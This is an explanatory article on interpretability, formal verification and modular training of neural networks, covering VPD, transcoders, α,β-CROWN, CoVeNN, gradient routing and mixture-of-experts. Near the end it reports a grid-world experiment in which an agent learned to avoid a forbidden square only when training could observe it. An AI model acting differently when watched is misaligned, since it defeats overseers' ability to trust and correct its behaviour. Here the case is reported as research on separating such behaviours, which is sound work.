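The loss of 2.72 shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights, but it doesn't show that 205 pieces per token are enough. With only those pieces, the loss is 2.94, and the model gives correct tokens about 20% less probability on a geometric average. It predicts about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. Leaving the supposedly unneeded pieces on by random amounts lowers the loss to 2.84, so together they contribute something.

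The results are worse when a search algorithm chooses the removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so at 160 steps, removing the supposedly unneeded pieces chosen by the search made the model much worse than uniform guessing.

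The importance estimates come from a large network. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. An analyst can check the estimates by removing pieces and comparing outputs, but can't tell from the decomposition alone which pieces matter for a new input.

### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the decomposition isn't robust to 160 steps or more, but argue that complete robustness is too strict a demand. In a network with superposition, circuits not in use still add a little noise. This is normally harmless because the noise mostly cancels, but a search algorithm can remove the circuits that happen to push the result down and keep those that push it up.

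In the earlier example, 64 active features each shifted a reading by about 1/64. If half the shifts are downward and the search removes them all, the remaining 32 add up to 0.5. This reaches the threshold at which an absent feature seems present, even though the network was working properly before the removals.

They propose a practical standard, which is that a decomposition needs to withstand the removals people would actually make, on the inputs they care about. For example, someone who removes the pieces a model needs for biology is unlikely to happen to choose a combination that exploits the noise in a passage about football.

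This is a reasonable answer for someone editing a model, but it probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same removals on all 128 passages in a batch to stop it from exploiting the noise in a single text. A combination that ruins predictions across a whole batch is more likely to reflect a systematic flaw. They also expect that better search methods can achieve much greater robustness. Testing the harmful combinations on fresh passages would help separate real flaws from noise. Nobody yet knows how much robustness merging requires, and Bushnaq and colleagues call this their main uncertainty.

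### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when everything else is removed, and found six. They form two easily described paths. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

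The six pieces don't fully explain the prediction, because they promote "her" but don't hold back the parts of the model that would predict something else. When a search chose which other pieces to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues required the set to withstand harmful combinations of other pieces, it grew to 150 pieces, not all of which they claim to understand. Even then, the search could lower the probability to 0.443.

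Another of their examples shows what the smaller kind of explanation gets wrong. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention pieces in the second layer from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so those pieces matter. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same pieces from a larger set they had identified for this prediction. With everything outside the set off, the probability stayed at about 1, which would suggest that the pieces are irrelevant. With the harmful combination on, it fell to 0.021, so only this stricter test predicted the full model's behaviour.

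The explanations overlap somewhat. The robust set for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, and 95 of them are also in the princess sentence's set of 150, at the same positions. An analyst who had understood the princess set would still have 65 new pieces to study for the prince, although the sentences differ only in one word and the pronoun that follows.

### Tracing circuits between features

Researchers trace circuits between features more often than between pieces of weights. They use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but use a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the predicted outputs of several later layers. For a given input, researchers estimate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the network's output, then draw the strongest influences as a graph.

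Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders leave an unexplained remainder. Adding it back as a fixed term restores the correct output for that input, but doesn't explain where that term comes from.

Published figures for this remainder are hard to compare. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features reduced the model's performance to the level GPT-4 had reached after 10% of its training compute. VPD's figure of 8–27% is for all the decomposed matrices at once, but in a far smaller model, and the comparison is fair only if both models were trained about equally efficiently.

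They also compared VPD directly with transcoders, which they used to replace all four MLP layers of their own model. At the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested both methods on a range of matching objectives, although VPD's results depended less on which objective it was trained on.

VPD had a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting, in which a larger set of features divides a broad feature into several narrow ones. Extreme splitting leads to the lookup table. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders 32,000 features instead of 4,000, the number in use grew almost in proportion. When they gave VPD eight times as many subcomponents, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000.

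Neither method's graphs are full explanations. A graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule behind that influence, and nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. This limitation matters for attention, where the score from one token to another within a head is an exact sum of contributions, each from a pair of subcomponents. In the second layer, 15 subcomponents on one side and 48 on the other make 720 pairs, and an analyst can study each pair's contribution separately.

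The model then converts the scores into shares that total 100%, after which the pairs' effects no longer simply add. Raising a token's score by 1 increases a 50% share to 73%, but a 1% share to only 2.7%. A pair's effect on where the head attends therefore depends on all the other pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues report preliminary signs that interactions inside MLP layers are simpler than they could be, but call this far from definitive.

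### Larger models

The VPD linkpost describes the approach as more or less ready for models people care about. A later test by other researchers gives reason for doubt. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model saw four passages on which a piece was active and one that belonged to a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, which learns features and pieces of weights together and switches each piece on when its feature is present:

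| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

In the two larger models, VPD's pieces were about as coherent as random groups of passages. Ignoring low-importance pieces made little difference, although it had helped in the original study. In Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces to suppress a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces when using ASPD, and 0.9 times as selective when using VPD.

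These results are not conclusive about what a well-tuned version of VPD could do. Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they applied it to single matrices, whereas the original study decomposed all 24 together. VPD also has several settings that need adjusting for each model.

ASPD's pieces are easier to read, but its training doesn't require that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's removal tests to a related method, but left them out because they generally made its results worse. ASPD's pieces may still combine well, but for the larger models there is no evidence that explanations of them merge. The method designed to make explanations merge has not yet produced readable pieces in those models.

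VPD tells circuits apart by when they are important, so circuits that are always used together look like one. This limit may matter more as models grow. In a reply under the linkpost, someone who appears to be one of VPD's developers says the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. VPD can still represent computation that is nearly always in use, as it did with two subcomponents that help heads attend to recent tokens.

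### When later layers compensate

All these methods judge a part by what happens when it is removed or weakened. This can be misleading because the rest of the network behaves differently in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt.

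Because the residual stream is a sum, they could also calculate how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred next token. Removing a layer should lower that score by at least this amount, and by more if later layers relied on its output. For most layers, the score fell by less. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss in score.

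Dropout, which trains networks to cope with missing neurons, can't explain this compensation because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues also found encouraging signs of separation. Attention layers other than the one that compensated barely changed their direct contributions.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the network overcorrected, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

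Possibly 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backup parts. Before the model converts the residual stream into a prediction, it divides the stream's vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up everything left in it. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5, and the scaling rises by 2%. Removing the head lowers the score to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Any part that writes to the stream can affect the contributions of all the others in this way.

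Because of self-repair, the effects of removing parts one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together. If two attention heads can each do the other's job, removing either one may do almost nothing, while removing both destroys the behaviour. An analyst who ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone would put both near the bottom.

VPD's stricter test deals with only half of this problem. An explanation that lists only one of two such heads can pass, because the output stays about the same whatever happens to the other. But an engineer who removed the listed head to stop the behaviour would see little change.

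## Can a formal guarantee about a network be built from guarantees about its layers?

Removing parts of a network can show that an explanation is wrong, but such experiments can't cover every input. In neural network verification, the user specifies a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a tool tries to prove that every input in the first set gives an output in the second. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images that differ from one photo of a cat by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and the acceptable outputs might be those where "cat" scores highest.

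A formal guarantee about a network is a Hoare triple {P} C {Q} in which the code C is the network. Since a network is a sequence of layers, a tool can prove {P} C₁ {R} for one layer and {R} C₂ {Q} for the next, then combine the two triples into a guarantee about both layers. The difficulty is choosing R, the condition that the first layer's output must satisfy.

### What intervals lose

The simplest choice of R is an interval for each neuron, with a lower and upper bound on its value. A tool can compute each layer's intervals from the previous layer's and then discard the earlier ones, so the work is proportional to the number of weights. The method is sound because the intervals always contain the true values, but they can be much wider than the true range.

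Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A tool that tracks only an interval for each neuron computes [0, 1] for both, which allows either one to be 0 while the other is 1, so it bounds the difference by [−1, 1]. The interval for each neuron is exact, but the intervals omit the fact that the two neurons are always equal.

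Such losses build up with depth. For example, suppose a and b both lie in [−1, 1], and ignore the ReLUs. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives back a and b. The intervals grow to [−2, 2] in the first layer and stay there in the second, so they have doubled even though the values haven't changed. After 20 layers alternating in this way, the intervals are [−1024, 1024].

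### Keeping track of dependencies

A tool can avoid this by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the network's inputs, a method called linear relaxation. In the example with two ReLUs, x is never negative, so both neurons equal x and the tool computes x − x = 0.

If x can be anywhere in [−1, 1], the ReLU has a bend at 0, so no single line fits it, but it lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the difference between the two neurons lies in [−1/2, 1/2]. This is tighter than the [−1, 1] that intervals give, but the exact difference is 0. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, and 1/2 gives the tightest bound here.

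The tool can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one, a method called branch-and-bound. If x is negative, both neurons are 0, and otherwise both are x, so the difference is 0 in either case. The cases multiply like paths through a program, so 30 neurons that might be on either side of their bend can require 2³⁰ cases.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two methods. The α part searches for good slopes, and the β part uses the conditions of each case when computing the bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool won the field's annual competition that year.

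Probably no tool can avoid the explosion of cases on every network, since deciding whether some input violates such a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. One of the competition's benchmarks turns logic puzzles into networks using constructions similar to those in the proof. For the condition "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 or 1, a neuron can compute ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per condition, and two per variable to exclude values between 0 and 1, verifying the network amounts to solving the puzzle. α,β-CROWN still solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

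### What the tools can prove

The competition's best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. In 2017, some of the benchmark's 186 checks took days or didn't finish. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A deliberately minimal competitor that used linear relaxation without splitting proved only 54 of those 139. Most of the proofs therefore needed some splitting, even in networks this small.

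The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Results were much weaker on the vision transformers, which had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. The benchmark's designers had already removed images that a simpler method could handle, so the success rate on all images would be higher. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers also removed images with known counterexamples.

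The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If the permitted changes to the input are tiny, most ReLUs stay on one side of their bend and act as linear functions, even in a large network. Transformers also multiply activations together and use softmax to turn attention scores into weights that sum to one, and linear approximations fit those operations less well.

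Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but doesn't remove the problem. On six image classifiers trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 checks.

### Contracts between pieces of a network

Linear relaxation recovers precision by relating neurons to the network's inputs, so the verifier no longer treats each layer separately. This takes a lot of memory in deep networks. Duong, Shriver and colleagues returned to contracts in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025). Their tool, CoVeNN, cuts a network into up to three pieces and runs an existing verifier on each. The contract at a cut is an interval for every neuron there, which the piece before the cut must guarantee and the piece after it may assume.

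The tool finds these intervals by guessing and checking. In the paper's small example, two neurons sit at the cut:

1. A rough analysis of the first piece gives the intervals [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], which are too wide to prove the property.
2. On sampled inputs, the values stay within [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. These intervals are probably too narrow to hold for all inputs.
3. The tool tries something in between, [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can't prove this, but the attempt yields bounds that it has proved, [−4, 4] and [−7, 7].
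4. With these as its assumption, the second piece passes.

Duong and colleagues tested 140 properties on seven networks, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 of them, while the same verifier applied to whole networks proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11. On the deepest network, which had 110 layers and about 706,000 parameters, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties and neither whole-network tool proved any.

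The gain came largely from lower memory use. On the one image classifier small enough for the whole-network verifier to handle, CoVeNN did not split the network and proved the same number of properties as that verifier. Using less memory is still a benefit of working in parts, and it resembles Abductor's ability to analyse Linux without loading all of it at once.

More cuts would save more memory but lose more information. If a cut fell between the two ReLU neurons and the subtraction, the contract would give each neuron the interval [0, 1]. Both intervals are already exact, so refinement could not tighten them, and the second piece would still have to allow a difference anywhere in [−1, 1]. CoVeNN limits this loss by preferring late cuts and large pieces, and the verifier tracks dependencies within each piece.

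Software has less of this problem because little information usually crosses an interface. The contract of `find` needed only one relation, between `id` being 0 and the result being null. In a network whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, about four million numbers pass from one layer to the next for a text of 1,000 tokens. A single token's vector has 8.4 million pairs of coordinates that might be related. The boundary between layers is as clear as the one between functions, but there is no known short summary of what passes through it.

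Tracking relations only within small packs of variables, as Astrée does, would probably not be enough for a neural network. In a network with superposition, small packs would leave out many weak connections whose combined effect could matter.

### A whole network as one part

Contracts are more practical for a whole network than for its layers, because engineers choose the network's inputs and outputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applies contracts to vehicles and other machines that contain networks. Its method is to prove that the rest of the system is safe if the network meets some condition, then prove separately that the network meets it. The condition can be short for a collision-avoidance network with five outputs.

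The condition also has to mean the same thing on both sides of the interface. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interface doesn't preserve the meaning they depend on. In a chatbot example from the competition, a small classifier detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the property is that the classifier answers correctly everywhere in a box around several rewordings of one question. α,β-CROWN proved 418 such properties, including some for a second classifier that handles medical questions, and disproved 662. The proofs cover the classifiers but not the language model, so a new rewording could fall outside the box.

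### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Verifiers usually work without an explanation of how the network computes its answer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether such an explanation could shorten a proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

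One can prove this by running a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. But the researchers had also worked out the mechanism. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They used this knowledge in two stages. First, they proved that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the others too. Then they grouped together all numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case for them.

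| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third takes only 16 times less work than the second, and its guarantee is 25 points weaker. Among the shortest proofs, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. This makes the length and strength of a proof a useful test of an explanation, since a plausible explanation that leaves out part of the mechanism will produce a weak guarantee.

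### Noise that the proof can't ignore

The parts that nobody could explain were the hardest to handle. The head's attention scores depend on a product of several matrices. One simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", dominates that product, and the next strongest is about 600 times weaker. To save work, Gross and colleagues tried to find the dominant pattern in each matrix separately and bound the remainder.

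Each leftover was small, but the proof included no information about how the leftovers combine, so it had to assume the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. Noise from superposition has a similar gap between its typical size and its worst case.

Multiplying the matrices out would show that the leftover errors mostly cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, a network's parts can work together reliably without any compact proof that they do. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would mean giving up soundness.

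Their models had one layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to MLP layers in networks that do a simple kind of arithmetic. Checking a layer with a million weights on 10,000 inputs takes about ten billion operations. The paper's target is a proof that can be checked in a number of operations that grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about a million here. It reaches this target by interpreting the neurons as jointly approximating an integral.

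With several layers, errors also pass from one to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of features. The proof limits the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If every layer has K = 2 and adds an error of 0.01, the total error after ten layers is at most 10.23, about a thousand times the error of one layer. Real errors may grow far less, because they seldom point in the direction a layer stretches most.

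Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof considers only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In the MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60% while reducing reconstruction accuracy very little. The proof then gives a meaningful limit on the error for a single MLP layer, but still not for the whole model.

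Other researchers have turned to narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on a stated set of inputs, and whether the circuit needs each of its connections. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably keep working throughout a region of inputs, so its method is limited to what that verifier can handle.

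## Can networks be trained to be modular, and at what cost?

Verifiers and interpretability tools usually have to work with whatever structure a network has after training. Researchers have also tried several ways of changing the training so that the network ends up with separable parts. These methods require anywhere from a few per cent more computing power to a thousand times as much.

### What ordinary training rewards

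Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if only one is modular. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) adds that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on large weights. Training therefore doesn't favour placing neurons near the ones they work with. Brains may favour this placement because long connections take up space and use energy.

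Simulated evolution gives similar results. A program makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that best meet a goal. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, a constant goal usually leads to non-modular networks. Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance but make it less modular.

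Kashtan and Alon found an exception in 2005 when they repeatedly changed the goal, with each new goal combining the same subgoals in a different way. The networks evolved a module for each subgoal and adapted to each change by rewiring the connections between modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change, and not in some types of network.

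A language model's training text also contains many tasks that share subtasks. But developers usually mix all kinds of text in every batch, so the overall goal hardly changes from one step to the next. This probably removes most of the pressure towards modules.

Modules can also arise under a constant goal if connections have a cost. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks that saw eight pixels and had to report whether there was a target pattern on both the left and the right. In some runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In others, it also favoured networks with shorter connections. The modularity score in this table is the one used earlier for GPT-2's attention heads:

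| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |

Clune and colleagues found perfectly accurate networks at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selecting for accuracy alone didn't produce modular ones. The connection cost also raised modularity on a task that required combining all eight pixels, so clusters in a network's wiring are weak evidence that its task divides the same way.

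These networks were tiny and evolved, so we can learn little about transformers from the numbers. But Liu and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary training by giving neurons positions and penalising long connections, and obtained modular networks for many simple tasks.

### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited connections much more strictly. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few dimensions of the residual stream.

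The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. At equal overall loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

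The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses, so the interface is small enough for an analyst to check every connection. By contrast, the six main channels of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and some parts left out of the explanation add another 1,217.

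Gao and colleagues could still use the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so two brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100. They predicted that long nested lists would therefore make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for an explanation than a good score on the examples used to find it.

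A zero weight between two parts guarantees that one has no direct effect on the other, though it may still have an indirect effect through the parts in between. Some nodes in the circuits also have other functions. Gao and colleagues removed everything outside a circuit at once, and they acknowledge that full confidence would require a stricter test.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

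Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Larger sparse models had a better balance of ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

### Sending updates to chosen parts

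In ordinary training, each example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that lets developers choose which parts of a network learn from which data. They label some of the data and prevent those examples from updating weights outside a chosen region. The network still computes its outputs in the usual way.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues limited the updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although their updates weren't restricted. They call this absorption, and propose that once a region contains useful features for a topic, the network also uses them on related, unlabelled text, so it has less need to learn the same features elsewhere.

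A second experiment shows that a clear boundary doesn't ensure a narrow interface. Cloud and colleagues sent the updates for 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them for general language. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology than before the deletion, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so some of the biology had been confined to the deleted neurons.

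Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence by switching the region off while training on some of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the network had to learn to work without it. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. This slowed learning on other subjects by 5–6%. After they deleted the region, restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

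Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge meant for one region leaks into the rest of a network. They trained a model with a region for Spanish on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million tokens, the rest of the network learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest they measured had only 64 million parameters.

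Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled up a related method, GRAM, to models with 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds small modules to each MLP layer, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of a core block, which is always on, and whichever modules the developer has switched on:

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, E₁, E₂ and so on are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0.

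The main test used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters of the MLP layers, and training the model took no more computation than training an ordinary one. With these modules, one training run could replace five separate runs that each left out different subjects.

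GRAM's advantage was clearest when only half the training data had labels. On subjects that were supposed to be missing, GRAM did as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. Models trained without the labelled sensitive text did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because they still learned from sensitive text in the unlabelled half. General language skills are enough to predict much of a virology paper, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that most of the knowledge leaked.

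The model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, even though the developers had never trained it with all four on. This is a compositional result about performance, but it covers only two of the eight possible on/off settings for the other three modules.

Each module still reads the whole residual stream and can write to all of it, so GRAM gives each module a boundary and a way to turn it on or off, but not a narrow interface. Roland and colleagues also let half of the specialised updates change the core, because this makes the model more capable, although it reduces the separation somewhat. They don't yet know how later training, such as training to follow instructions, affects the separation.

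*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Training on hazardous text updates only those experts and the routers, while ordinary text can't be routed to those experts. The shared parts, including attention, stay frozen during the move, so any hazardous knowledge they already contain stays there.

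Cloud and colleagues also separated two behaviours of an agent moving around a five-by-five grid. The agent was supposed to reach a square called "diamond" and avoid one called "ghost", but the training process could only sometimes identify which square the agent had reached. The agent received information about when the process could do so. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost at those times and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

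Gradient routing sent the updates for the two behaviours to separate modules, and Cloud and colleagues then used only the diamond module. When 5% of squares were identifiable, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many. The result is encouraging, but the environment was very simple and the researchers knew both behaviours in advance.

### Penalising links between clusters

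Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons into clusters and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. They measured success with

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Two random clusters of equal size give a C of about 0.5. The best clusters found in an ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6. Training with the extra reward raised C to 1 in a small transformer that still solved its arithmetic task perfectly.

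However, the clusters didn't become more specialised. In image classifiers, some clusters handled particular classes, but this also happened without the reward. In a version of Google's Gemma model trained on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised by type of question, and the modular model performed worse than the ordinary one.

The method made circuits smaller. Without the reward, the circuits for individual classes in an image classifier had 61% more parameters on average. An analyst would therefore have less to examine, but would still have to find out what each cluster does.

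The clusters probably failed to specialise partly because Golechha and colleagues assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, so nothing linked a cluster to a subject. Gradient routing uses labels to create this link. The restriction also covered only part of each network. In GPT-2, for example, it applied to the MLP matrices, so information could still pass between clusters through attention.

### Do experts specialise by meaning?

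Mixture-of-experts models are the one modular-looking design in wide use. Developers use them mainly because each token passes through only a few experts, which saves computation. An expert has a clear boundary and adds nothing directly to a token that the router sends elsewhere, but attention can bring in that expert's output from earlier tokens. An expert's interface is also as wide as an ordinary MLP layer's.

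Experts' specialities depend partly on how the router works. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that experts tend to specialise by topic when the router makes one choice for a whole text, and often by word class, such as nouns and verbs, when it chooses separately for each token.

Later research suggests that experts can specialize in narrow tasks without specializing in a single topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the later layers of the model OLMoE-1B-7B mostly do precise tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such an expert may receive text on any subject. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (2026) took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them by meaning. The features fell into many separate groups, though they were more closely related than random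 features. A label such as "the biology expert" would therefore usually be misleading.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found clearer meanings in much smaller experts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. When the same word appeared in different contexts, 86% of the experts it passed through were different, so the choice of experts depended on more than the word's surface form. But an expert this small is close to a single neuron, so the result is weak evidence about the large experts in most models. Sorting by the router can also make neurons look more selective than they are.

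Training can make experts specialise more. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of router in a 559-million-parameter model and found similar specialisation when the rest of the training was the same. *EMO* (2026) restricts the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts. Since a document is usually about one subject, groups of experts can specialise in a subject without labelled data. The goal is for a group to be usable on its own.

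Complete separation would be wasteful, because every expert would have to learn basic language from its own share of the data. Roland and colleagues also considered DEMix, an older design with a separate expert for each subject and no shared core block, which performed poorly for this reason when some subjects had little data. A shared core avoids this duplication, but specialised knowledge can leak into it.

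### Why the trade is easier for programmers

Programmers also accept some overhead for clean interfaces. For example, calling a function to read a value can take longer than reading it directly from memory. But a compiler can often remove this overhead, and, as Parnas noted, a modular design and a tangled one may produce identical machine code. People can work on the readable version while the computer runs the fast one. A sparse network has no separate fast version, so making it readable adds computation for every token.

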